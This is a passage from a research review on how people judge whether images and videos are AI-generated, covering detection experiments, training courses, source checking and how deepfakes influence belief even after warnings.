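These figures may not apply to ordinary pictures. People choose challenges they expect to be difficult, and posters gave the answer to only 37% of them. Commenters can also read what others have written, so the verdict isn't a count of independent opinions.

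Over the year, the odds that the community would misjudge a real item rose by about 16% a month, or about fivefold in total if the trend was steady. The community's accuracy on AI-generated items improved at a similar pace, although that trend was just short of statistical significance. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not fall significantly, although the paper's introduction states that it declined. In signal-detection terms, the community's criterion seems to have shifted towards answering "AI-generated" while its sensitivity stayed about the same. Elmas notes that the trend could also reflect better generators or a change in what people posted.

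Elmas selected comments that gave a verdict along with a word such as "because", and used language models to sort 10,745 of them by kind of reason. A comment could contain several kinds.

| Kind of reason | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| A visible or audible feature, such as a hand, a shadow or a voice | 70.5% |
| Whether the scene is plausible, or who would have made it | 20.7% |
| Whether things stay the same from frame to frame | 10.4% |
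| Knowledge of AI tools and their typical failures | 8.1% |
| Personal expertise in the subject shown | 4.4% |
| Tracing the source, for example with a reverse image search | 3.9% |

The plausibility figure is the least certain, because the two people who labelled a test sample often disagreed about that category. The figure for tracing the source is probably too low, because the rules forbid posting the answer to a challenge and a link to the source would usually reveal it.

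Elmas also examined 821 short summaries that the bot wrote of whole discussions, and 20.6% of them mentioned evidence about the source. Elmas interprets this as a sign that communities filter out weak evidence and amplify strong evidence. But arithmetic could explain much of the increase from comments to summaries. If 3.9% of comments cite a source, a discussion with six comments has a 21% chance of containing at least one that does. Nearly all the summaries also came from requests for help, where the rule against revealing answers doesn't apply.

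Comments with reasons were right 66% of the time on the challenges, compared with 72% for the community's overall score. Elmas concludes that people rely too much on visible features that are poor evidence and too little on tracing the source. This is plausible, but Elmas reports how often each kind of reason came with the verdict "AI", not how often it came with a correct verdict. For example, commenters who mentioned lettering were about evenly split between "AI" and "real", but they could all have been reasoning well if some saw garbled signs and others legible ones.

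The rising suspicion is more relevant to rationalisation. If commenters were increasingly inclined to answer "AI" whatever they saw, some of their verdicts came partly from that expectation. Yet 78% of the comments that concluded "AI" cited a feature of the item itself. Few people would give the prevalence of fake videos as their reason for calling one fake.

This is what one would expect if people were rationalising, but a suspicious viewer may also need less evidence, and so treat a slightly odd shadow as decisive when a year earlier they would have ignored it. In that case, the shadow did contribute to the verdict, and the commenter's explanation is only missing the suspicion. To tell these explanations apart, Elmas would need to know whether the same commenters would have flagged the item without the shadow.

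### Reasons for trusting and doubting evidence photographs

In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, participants judged photographs of the kind people submit in disputes. Whichever verdict they gave, they had to choose one to three reasons from a list of ten. They could also add an explanation in their own words, and did so in 1,574 of 2,720 responses. Four AI models judged the same pictures and explained all but one of their answers.

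The best-known result from these explanations, a "no-anomaly" default, applies mostly to the AI models and doesn't describe how people usually justify trusting a picture. When GPT-5.1 judged a picture to be real, 96% of its explanations said only that nothing looked wrong, without naming anything specific in the image. The share was 79% for Qwen3-VL and 45% for each of two Gemini models, but only 14% for people.

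A vague explanation for judging a picture real needn't be a rationalisation. A viewer who searches the picture, finds nothing wrong and says so is describing the decision accurately. Pictures rarely contain proof that they are real, so the explanation is bound to be vague.

Intuition and everyday experience each appeared in roughly one in five of people's explanations and almost never in those of the models. One participant wrote that a picture "looks real, but feels off". Another said they had seen the same kind of damage when doing laundry. All four models judged an AI-generated picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes to be real, but a participant objected that nobody would plate burnt food like that.

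Many participants admitted to having only a hunch, or gave a prior belief about the world as their reason. This is some evidence against the idea that people always cover a hunch with a respectable reason. The list may have encouraged these answers, because "Intuitive, hard to explain" was one of its ten options. Participants wrote nothing in 42% of their responses, and we can't know whether they had no reason or didn't want to type one.

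Participants wrongly judged 51.3% of the real receipts to be fake, a higher share than in any other category. They explained these verdicts by pointing to creases, warped paper and uneven alignment, all of which are normal in printed receipts. Tan and colleagues conclude that people were reading too much into such details, and that telling them to watch for odd lettering wouldn't help because they already do.

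The participants did see creases and warping, but they drew the wrong conclusion from them, because real receipts also crease and warp. It is still unclear whether the creases led them to reject the receipts or whether they doubted the receipts first and then noticed the creases. Tan and colleagues also report that people who correctly accepted a receipt often wrote that it looked like a real receipt, while none of those who wrongly rejected one did. This difference doesn't show what caused the judgements, because hardly anybody would reject a receipt and then say that it looked real.

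Slower responses were less accurate. Participants were right in 72.0% of the fastest fifth of responses, which took about 12 seconds, and 60.6% of the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. Tan and colleagues interpret long response times as a sign that a picture was hard to judge. The times may also include choosing and writing reasons, so they don't show exactly how long people needed to decide.

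One AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted all the explanations, and Tan and colleagues warn that it may share the blind spots of the models it was assessing. Nearly all the human explanations were in Chinese, and the researchers analysed translations.

### "I cannot explain it exactly"

For *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Malte Högemann and two colleagues asked 104 German-speaking adults in April 2025 to judge 25 real and 25 AI-generated images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants could add a comment on why they thought an image was AI-generated. They were right 63.7% of the time overall, identifying about 68% of the AI-generated images and 59% of the real ones.

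The researchers sorted 511 comments on AI-generated images into 576 mentions. Of these, 190 were about style, such as overly smooth textures, and 178 were about objects or scenes that made no sense. Another 82 were about light and other physics, and 78 were about geometry. Intuition accounted for 48 (8%), well below its share in the legal evidence experiment, which had offered it as a ready-made answer. One person who cited intuition wrote, "The whole style reminds me of AI. I cannot explain it exactly".

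Participants recognised only 29% of the images from one generator, FLUX.1-dev, as AI-generated, and wrote 35 comments about them. Many described the pictures as too clean, too perfect or uncomfortable to look at, and few mentioned classic errors in shadows or reflections. Högemann and colleagues suggest that people are relying more on instinct as generators improve.

There were few comments largely because few people flagged these images. Assuming that only people who flagged an image explained why, participants commented on roughly 23% of the FLUX.1-dev images they had flagged and 29% of those from the other generators. The study has no earlier group for comparison, so it can't show that people rely on instinct more than they used to.

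The biggest gap is that the researchers left out comments on real photographs. Participants wrongly flagged about 41% of these photographs as AI-generated, and their reasons would have been the most useful for studying rationalisation, because a real photograph can't contain flaws left by a generator.

### What the reasons can and cannot prove

A feature can lead someone to judge a picture real or fake even if it is poor evidence. So when people name features that don't distinguish real pictures from AI-generated ones, they haven't necessarily made up their reasons afterwards.

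| | The feature produced the verdict | The viewer decided for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | Sees a merged hand and concludes that the picture is fake | Distrusts the source, then finds a merged hand |
| Poor evidence | Rejects a genuine receipt because it is creased | Distrusts the sender, then points to the creases |

Researchers can compare the reasons with the pictures to tell which row a case belongs to, but not which column, so they can't tell whether the reason is a rationalisation.

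Smooth skin was a poor cue for identifying StyleGAN2 faces, but it probably still influenced people's judgements. Someone who gave it as their reason could have accurately described what swayed them and still have been wrong about the face.

People can also notice a flaw without being able to name it. If asked to explain their judgement, many of the viewers who recognised Stable Diffusion faces in 17 milliseconds would probably have said that the face looked odd, or picked a specific feature to sound more precise. Picking a feature would be a rationalisation, even though the judgement itself rested on a real perception.

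How often people mention a feature is also a poor measure of its influence. Hands are easy to describe and well known for going wrong, while a backpack strap that merges into a jacket takes more words to describe. This may partly explain why viewers in the display-time experiment mentioned anatomy much more often than objects that couldn't work.

Some evidence suggests that the reasons people report are related to how they decide. Viewers who said they had relied on texture or smooth skin were more accurate with recent portraits and Firefly faces. These reports wouldn't predict accuracy if people chose their reasons at random. But people who know a lot about AI images may both judge them better and know which features to mention, even if they decided from an overall impression.

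### A direct test

Researchers have tested choice blindness with faces, abstract patterns, moral opinions and AI-written texts, but apparently not with judgements about whether a picture is real. The claim that viewers rationalise these judgements is therefore an inference from how people explain other choices. To test it directly, researchers would need to collect reasons they know to be false, as in the experiments with swapped photographs.

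An experiment could test whether the reasons people give actually led to their judgement by changing the picture after they answer. Participants would see an image for one second and answer "real" or "AI-generated", then see it again and explain their answer. For a randomly chosen group, the second showing would contain a flaw missing from the first, such as a sixth finger. Anyone in this group who cited the extra finger would be giving a reason that couldn't have produced their answer.

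A comparison group would see the sixth finger both when judging the image and when explaining their judgement. Suppose that 40% of those who answered "AI-generated" in this group named the finger as a reason, compared with 30% in the group where the researchers added it after the judgement. People would then cite the finger three-quarters as often when it couldn't have affected their judgement, so citing it would be weak evidence that it had. If hardly anyone named the added finger, viewers' explanations would deserve much more trust.

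Another group would also see the added flaw, but researchers would ask them what they could see now that suggested AI. This would show whether people distinguish new evidence from their original reason when the question makes the difference clear. Researchers would also have to ask at the end whether participants had noticed the change, since those who did might name the finger for that reason.

A second experiment would measure how much a flaw affects the verdict. Half the participants would see a picture with a malformed hand, and half would see the same picture with the hand repaired. If 70% called the first version AI-generated and 60% the second, the malformed hand would have raised that share by about 10 points. If 50% of the participants who saw the malformed hand had cited it as their reason, most of those who cited it would probably have given the same verdict without it.

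That result alone wouldn't prove that they were rationalising. Some might have noticed the hand first and judged the picture by it, but would have found another flaw if the hand had been normal. Researchers could reduce this problem by using pictures with only one visible flaw, and by asking some participants to think aloud from the moment the picture appeared. They could then check whether participants mentioned the hand before reaching a verdict, though thinking aloud might make participants search more carefully.

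## What slower thinking, checking and training add

Viewers who don't want to rely on their first impression of a picture can look longer, check where it came from, or learn beforehand how to spot AI-generated pictures. All of this takes time, and psychologists disagree about how often extra time and thought make a judgement more accurate.

### Two views of what shortcuts cost

In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argue that people can make the same decision in several ways, from weighing all the evidence to relying on a single cue, and that they trade expected accuracy against effort. This effort-accuracy view implies that shortcuts are usually somewhat less accurate. In computer simulations with tight deadlines, however, Payne and colleagues found that simple strategies did better than a thorough one that ran out of time.

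Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that weighing more information often fails to improve accuracy, even without a deadline. In 1996, he and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called take-the-best for judging which of two German cities is larger. Someone using the rule considers facts one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides on the first that favours one city. The rule was about as accurate as methods that combined all the facts. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explain that people who combine many facts have to estimate how much weight to give each one, often from few examples, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than the extra facts improve it.

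Suppose a viewer knows three independent cues to whether a picture is AI-generated. One is right 75% of the time and the other two are each right 55% of the time. Following the best cue alone gives 75% accuracy, while going with the majority gives 67%, because both weak cues are sometimes wrong when the strong one is right. A viewer who knew exactly how reliable each cue was would always follow the best one, so checking the others would take time without improving accuracy. If the weaker cues were each right 65% of the time, going with the majority would give 76%, one point more than the best cue alone.

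So either view can be right about a given set of pictures, depending on how good the remaining cues are and whether viewers know how much weight to give them.

### When a longer look is worth the time

A check is worth making when

gain in accuracy × stake > time taken × value of that time

The gain is the increase in the chance of a correct judgment, and the stake is how much worse a wrong judgment would be than a correct one. If the viewer would scroll on either way, the stake is zero.

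In the display-time experiment by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy on AI-generated images was 10 percentage points higher at 20 seconds than at one second. Over 200 such images, a viewer would catch 20 more fakes but spend an extra 63 minutes (200 × 19 seconds), or about three minutes per additional fake caught. Real feeds also contain photographs, and accuracy on those rose by only 5 points and stopped improving after five seconds.

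| Longer look | Extra time for 200 images | Errors avoided if half are AI-generated | Errors avoided if 10% are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5 seconds | 13 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| From 5 to 20 seconds | 50 minutes | 5 | 1 |
| From 1 to 20 seconds | 63 minutes | 15 | 11 |

For someone who values an hour at $20, the first four extra seconds cost about 2 cents per image, so they pay off if a mistake would cost at least 44 cents. The next 15 seconds cost about 8 cents and pay off only if a mistake would cost at least $3.33 when half the images are AI-generated, or about $17 when 10% are.

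By this calculation, scrolling past most pictures without checking them is sensible. But a mistake matters more when someone shares a picture, because part of the harm then falls on other people. A viewer who wanted to share three of the 200 images could spend 20 seconds on each and add less than a minute in total.

With newer generators, which leave fewer flaws, the same seconds probably buy less.

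### Making people think again

The clearest experiments on extra thought use news headlines. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked 1,635 people whether a series of headlines were accurate. One group first answered quickly while doing a memory task, which left them little capacity for thinking, and could then answer again with no constraints. Another group answered only once, without constraints.

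Participants believed false headlines more in their first answers than in their final ones, but this was not so for true headlines. The gap between Democrats and Republicans neither widened nor narrowed when participants thought again. The lack of widening is evidence against the theory that people use careful thought mainly to defend their own side.

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan and colleagues (2022) compared people who judged headlines with and without time pressure. Those under pressure were right 69.6% of the time and the others 72.7%. Time pressure made people somewhat worse at telling true headlines from false ones (sensitivity fell from 1.44 to 1.17), but it did not change response bias, so hurried readers were no more gullible or suspicious than the others.

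These results apply only partly to pictures. Someone who thinks longer about a headline may remember something relevant, such as that the politician in it left office last year. Viewers can rarely tell from memory whether a camera recorded a particular street scene, so extra time with a picture helps mostly by letting them see more of it. The headline results should apply best when viewers are judging whether a scene is plausible or a caption is true.

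In the headline experiment, participants improved on a second look although the headline had not changed. This suggests that thinking alone can help viewers, though some participants may not have taken in the headline properly the first time.

The experiment by Kamali and colleagues is the closest counterpart among experiments with pictures, because the researchers assigned viewing times at random. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* covers a related task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Participants were less accurate when aiming for one second per pair than for two or four, and six of the 20 couldn't keep to the one-second target.

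Studies that only record how long people choose to take give conflicting results. People take longer both when they are being careful and when they are stuck. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, splits answers at the median time of 34 seconds. Slower answers were right about origin 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for quicker ones, and right about whether the content was true 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3%. The researchers suggest that platforms could add prompts or short compulsory pauses, but they call the result exploratory. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the slowest answers were the least accurate. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites a test with deepfake videos in which slower answers were also more often wrong.

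In that paper, by Katie Gray and colleagues (2025), two groups of ordinary viewers judged the same StyleGAN3 faces. One group took 1.6 seconds per face and the other 2.3 seconds, but their sensitivity was almost identical (−0.49 and −0.47). A little more time doesn't help viewers who are misreading a cue.

Ivory and colleagues suggest that longer viewing may add little, because their participants beat chance on Firefly faces shown for 2.75 seconds. They didn't test longer displays, so their experiment can't show how much people would have gained with more time.

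Researchers could adapt the headline experiment to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of looking. Participants would see a picture for one second and judge whether it is real. Some would then reconsider in front of a blank screen, and others with the picture back in view. Any improvement in the blank-screen group would come from thinking alone, and any further improvement in the other group would come from looking again.

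People given more time don't necessarily use it well. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* cites an experiment on manipulated images in which only 2% of participants used a systematic strategy, such as carefully zooming in, without being told to. These strategies improved detection.

### Leaving the picture to check its source

Genuine photographs with false captions were the most common kind of misleading image in the collection by Chrysidis and colleagues. Looking more closely at such a photograph won't show that its caption is false, so the viewer has to find out where it came from. One way is a reverse image search, in which a search engine looks for other copies of the picture. A copy published before the supposed event disproves the caption. If the search finds no earlier copy, the viewer learns little, because a new fake and a new genuine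 photograph would both give that result.

Detection experiments mostly leave out the skill of looking images up online. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions*, Dominique Geissler and colleagues asked participants whether they had looked up any of the images, and counted a yes as a failed honesty check. That makes sense for a test of visual skill, but the scores are then a poor guide to how well people could do with a browser open. Geissler and colleagues acknowledge that reverse image search can work, but object that it is slow, tiring and has to be repeated for every suspicious picture. Few people in the Reddit comments mentioned having done it.

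The best-known research on source checking is about text. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, Stanford undergraduates and professional fact-checkers assess unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers left each site almost immediately and opened new tabs to see what others said about it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better conclusions than the other groups in less time.

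*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* cites Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online to check false news can make ordinary people more likely to believe it, mainly when their searches return low-quality sources. Something similar could happen with pictures, because a search for a viral fake may return dozens of posts that repeat its caption. The same paper describes an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which included advice on checking sources. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell true from false news by 26.5%, but the improvement did not last.

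Watermarks and signed records can establish an image's origin when they are present, as SynthID did for some of the Maduro pictures. Viewers learn much less from their absence. Geissler and colleagues note that many AI-generated images carry no watermark or useful metadata, and Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, add that labels can disappear when people crop, screenshot or repost a picture. Suppose that 30% of the AI-generated images someone sees carry a readable mark and no real photographs do. Finding the mark would prove that a picture is AI-generated, but if the viewer had put the chance of that at 20%, finding no mark would lower it only to about 15%.

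The checking condition also applies to searching. Suppose that a two-minute search raises the chance of a right verdict from 65% to 95%. At $20 an hour the search costs 67 cents, so it is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $2.22. Looking at the picture for 15 more seconds takes an eighth of the time, but is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $3.33. The numbers for the search are invented, but the advantage should hold whenever a search can find decisive evidence that the picture doesn't contain.

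When lives are at stake, even a disruptive check is worthwhile. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated image showing severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, which delayed 32 services. If sending a train over a damaged bridge would do 10,000 times as much harm as the delays, stopping the trains makes sense even if the chance that the damage is real is only slightly above one in 10,000. If an expert had recognised the image as fake, damage would have seemed much less likely, but only an inspection could show that the bridge was sound.

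### Training people to find flaws

Gray and colleagues tested a five-minute course on StyleGAN3 faces. They showed people six AI-generated faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then gave them up to 20 practice faces with feedback on each answer. Separate groups took the test with or without the course. Participants were either ordinary viewers or super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

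| Group | d′ untrained | d′ trained | c untrained | c trained | Time per face, untrained and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 1.6 s and 3.0 s |
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.32 | −0.02 | 2.2 s and 4.3 s |

Training changed both sensitivity and bias. Trained ordinary viewers caught 51% of the AI-generated faces, compared with 31% for untrained ones, and no longer tended to judge AI-generated faces as more real than real ones. But their sensitivity was only about zero, meaning they flagged real faces about as often as AI-generated ones and couldn't tell the two apart.

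A second test asked viewers to pick the AI-generated face from a pair, which leaves little room for response bias. Ordinary viewers were right 48% of the time with training and 42% without it. Super-recognisers were right 64% of the time with training and 54% without it. Some of the gain therefore came from a better ability to tell generated faces from real ones. Super-recognisers gained as much as ordinary viewers, and Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers' natural advantage doesn't come from spotting flaws.

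Trained viewers took almost twice as long per face. Among trained ordinary viewers in the single-face test, those who took longer were better at telling real faces from fake ones (a correlation of 0.32), while untrained viewers showed no reliable link. Extra time may help once people know what to look for, but the link did not appear in the test with pairs of faces.

The training for US intelligence analysts covered whole scenes as well as portraits. The 32 analysts judged 40 images, listened to a 30-minute presentation, and judged 40 more. Two groups saw the same two sets of images in opposite orders. According to the paper, training raised accuracy by 9 points overall and by 14 points on real images.

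Those estimates don't measure the effect of training, because they subtract one group's improvement from the other's. Both groups had the training, so the subtraction cancels its effect and mostly leaves the difference in difficulty between the two image sets. The average of the two improvements is a better estimate. One group went from 72% to 73% and the other from 68% to 78%, an average gain of about 5.5 points. The same calculation gives about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones, so the analysts improved mostly by catching more fakes, although the paper concludes that they improved by trusting more real photographs.

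The paper's signal-detection analysis avoids the problem by averaging over both groups. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, and c fell by 0.12, a small, unreliable shift towards answering "AI-generated". The gain in sensitivity therefore seems real, but no group took both tests without training, so practice may have contributed.

How the advice reaches people also matters. The intelligence paper cites an experiment in which written checklists of flaws, without examples or feedback, produced no reliable improvement. Geissler and colleagues compared five short lessons with 1,200 Americans, using images from several sources:

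- written tips about typical errors
- the same tips with example images
- a game in which players click on the error
- ten rounds of guessing with feedback
- an explanation of how image generators work

The best lessons improved recognition of AI-generated images by up to 13 points, and participants did not become more suspicious of real ones.

### Training on the whole face

Because the best-known flaws go out of date, Dawel and colleagues directed participants' attention to six qualities of the whole face: symmetry, proportion, attractiveness, expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reports that 45 participants completed six blocks of 96 tasks. In each task they learned whether a face was real or AI-generated and rated it on one of the six qualities. Nobody told them how the qualities differed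 between real and AI-generated faces.

All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. Their confidence matched their accuracy only after the training. A comparison with people who took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if it nearly doubled, participants must have started at about 50% or lower. Part of the improvement may have come from correcting a misread cue, such as good proportions. Someone who is right 40% of the time would be right 60% of the time by reversing every answer. If the accuracy figure counts real and AI-generated faces equally, a change in response bias cannot explain a gain this large, because answering "AI-generated" more often raises accuracy on AI-generated faces but lowers it on real ones.

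It is less clear that the six qualities made the training work. Participants also saw hundreds of faces labelled with the right answer, and might have learned as much from the labels alone. A comparison group that saw the same labelled faces without rating them would test this.

A team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training online. MacLaurin, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour and that participants became faster. Gray's course had made its participants slower. The difference may arise because a person searching for a middle tooth has to inspect the mouth, while someone who has learned what AI-generated faces generally look like can judge at once. If so, the best training may improve quick impressions instead of replacing them with slower judgements, which fits Gigerenzer's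 view better than the effort-accuracy view.

### Newer generators and lasting effects

Dawel's training has so far been shown to work only on StyleGAN faces. She says in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that her team is still working on making the benefits last.

Guo and colleagues tested training across five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5's image tool. They randomly assigned 524 people to one generator and one of two courses. The general course covered flaws from all five generators, and the specific course covered only flaws from the one that person was assigned. The table shows accuracy on single images before and after training.

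| Generator | General course | Specific course |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% to 67.6% | 58.0% to 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% to 72.0% | 65.1% to 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD, a later adversarial network | 72.8% to 77.3% | 70.0% to 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% to 81.2% | 89.4% to 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% to 75.7% | 82.0% to 93.9% |

Images from the newest generators were the easiest to recognise before training. Guo and colleagues attribute this to an over-perfect style that people notice without help. Their study used the generators' direct outputs, and images that people choose to post are probably harder to recognise.

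The general course did not help people judge GPT-5 images and made them worse at judging Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. Accuracy on real photographs fell in both cases, and also for StyleGAN3, which suggests that participants had begun to see in real photographs the flaws they had learned to look for. The specific course caused no reliable fall on real photographs, but it prepared people for the one generator they were about to face, and people scrolling through a feed don't know which generator to expect. The general course is therefore the more realistic test, and its results for the newest generators are discouraging.

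Participants also scored higher when a real and an AI-generated face appeared side by side, and Guo and colleagues recommend that apps show authentic pictures for comparison. The formulas for single items and pairs predict this advantage even if people perceive the faces no better. Before the general course, accuracy in the GPT-5 group was 75.1% on single images, which predicts 83% on pairs if participants had no response bias. Their accuracy on pairs was 80.8%.

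The benefits of training can last for months. Of the 524 participants, 342 returned five months later, and accuracy had not fallen reliably in any group. Most of the follow-up images had appeared in the test after training, so participants may have remembered them, but results were similar for 20 new images. The third of participants who did not return may have retained less of the training. Gray and colleagues ran no follow-up, but they cite an earlier version of *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, by Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, in which the effect of training on StyleGAN2 faces lasted at least 20 days.

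## How AI-generated media gets believed, and what follows

Someone who mistakes an AI-generated video for real footage has not always learned anything false about the world, and a fake can still influence someone who recognises it. Four different things can happen after a person sees such an item:

- The viewer takes it for a recording.
- The viewer believes the claim attached to it, such as the caption or the words that somebody in the video speaks.
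- The viewer changes an attitude, for example by thinking worse of a politician.
- The viewer acts, by sharing the item, signing a petition, sending money or stopping a train.

### Each outcome without the others

In August 2026, people shared AI-generated portraits that supposedly showed two police officers who had just died in a car crash near Middlesbrough, according to Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026). Anyone who took the portraits for photographs was wrong about what the officers looked like but right that they had died. Conversely, people who could see that AI had made the pictures of Maduro's arrest still had good reason to believe he had been arrested.

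Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, measured credibility, belief and attitude in the same people. In spring 2023, 802 Austrians each saw one of four versions of a Facebook post with a short clip of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The authentic version showed her talking about Christian values in Europe. In the other three, the caption falsely claimed that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these used the authentic clip, and another used a "cheapfake", a clip the researchers edited with ordinary tools to add words from other interviews. The last used a deepfake, in which a voice imitator spoke the false message and an app matched the lips to it. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

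| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Authentic clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but its confidence intervals and overall average imply 2.73.)

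In a study by Weikmann and colleagues, participants found the deepfake the least credible version, yet those who saw it believed the false claim more than those who saw the authentic post. The researchers tested whether credibility explained the fakes' effect on belief and found no sign that it did. Only the deepfake reliably lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity, although the cheapfake changed beliefs at least as much.

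These effects were small. Average belief after the deepfake was at the midpoint of the scale, so the typical viewer went from mild disbelief to being undecided. Chance could explain the small differences between the three misleading versions in their effects on belief and integrity. For three other false statements, about EU politicians and rules, the version people had seen made no reliable difference.

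Attitudes can also change without action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers written conversations with AI, not pictures. In one experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with how much their attitudes changed (0.85), but not with whether the conversation changed their behaviour (−0.16). If the same is true of video, researchers who ask viewers only what they think of a politician can't tell how those viewers will vote. Some people also share obvious fakes as jokes, without believing anything false.

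### Realism and evidence

How far a picture changes someone's belief about an event depends on whether they think it is a recording and on how much a recording would prove. In probabilities,

belief in the claim = r × s + (1 − r) × p

Here r is the viewer's estimate of the chance that the item is a recording, s is the chance that the claim is true if the item is a recording, and p is the chance that the claim is true if it is not. The value of p is roughly what the viewer would have thought without the item.

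Suppose two people think there is a 5% chance that a bridge has collapsed, and then see a picture of it in ruins. If the picture is a recording, the chance of a collapse is perhaps 95%. If it is not, the chance stays at 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that the picture is a recording ends up 77% sure of the collapse, while someone who is 30% sure ends up at 32%. If the picture instead shows police cars parked near the bridge, a recording might raise the chance of a collapse only to 20%, and the same two people end up at 17% and 10%. A realistic look therefore matters far more when the picture, if real, would be strong evidence for the claim.

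Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, studied both factors with 212 American adults, who saw 40 images with headlines. Half were photorealistic Midjourney images from a Reddit forum, and the researchers wrote a false headline to fit each one. The other half were real news pictures with true headlines. The subjects included accidents, animals and natural disasters, but not politics or health, which they avoided so that existing attitudes would matter less.

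Participants first saw each image alone and rated how realistic and surprising it was. They then saw the headline and rated how much evidence the image gave for it. Afterwards they saw all the pairs again and rated how much they believed each headline. All scales ran from 0 to 10.

Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point its image scored on realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point on evidence. An image that scored three points higher on both scales therefore went with belief about two points higher. That difference is large compared with the gap between average belief in the true headlines (4.81) and the false ones (4.14). How surprising an image was did not predict belief.

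These are associations, and the same people gave both sets of ratings. Participants rated the evidence with the headline in view, so those who already found a headline believable may have decided that the image supported it. The realism result is less open to this problem because participants rated realism before they saw the headline, but a scene may look more realistic because it is likely. The analysis also adds the two effects together, but under the formula, realism should matter more when an image gives strong evidence. Since every headline came with an image, the experiment can't show how much an image adds to text.

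The researchers then told participants which headlines were false. Belief in those headlines fell by only about half, to 2.13, although participants were supposed to answer on the basis of the correction. The more realistic images did not make corrections less effective or more likely to be forgotten a week later.

Looking at the images closely may have slightly reduced belief in the false headlines. Another 150 people judged the headlines without rating the images first, and their belief in the false ones averaged 4.41, compared with 4.14 among those who had rated the images. Belief in the true ones was almost identical (4.78 and 4.81). The researchers call this result preliminary because the effect was small and came from comparing two separate experiments.

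### Influence after a warning

According to the formula, someone who is certain a video is fake should believe only what they would have believed without seeing it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments using videos they made themselves.

In the first two experiments, a fictional local official named John Carter appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Participants saw a deepfake, real footage of an actor playing Carter, or, in the control group, the real footage with slot machine noise covering the confession. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others a specific warning that somebody had identified this video as one. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible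 to say". The table shows the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 275 American participants.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession covered by noise | −0.29 | – | – |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control video. With the specific warning, it still raised the rating by 0.91 points, so about 37% of its influence remained. That percentage is imprecise because each group had only 34 to 48 people, but the warning also left much of the influence in place in the other two experiments.

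The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, although it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also weakened the effect of the real confession, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings.

Some participants may not have believed the specific warning, so the researchers looked separately at people who had read a warning, watched a deepfake and said they thought it was one. Of these 129 people across the three experiments, 64 (50%) still gave the content of the video as a reason for judging the person in it guilty. In the third experiment, that person was a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat.

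The answers are also evidence about whether people know the reasons for their judgements. In the second experiment, which assigned warnings at random, the specific warning raised the average belief that the deepfake was fake from 0.27 to 1.88. Of the 28 people in that group who thought it was fake, 20 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and only 12 mentioned the warning, though it had clearly influenced many of them. Those who left it out may have been rationalising, or the warning may have led them to look for flaws and find real ones.

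There are several possible reasons why a video goes on influencing people after a warning.

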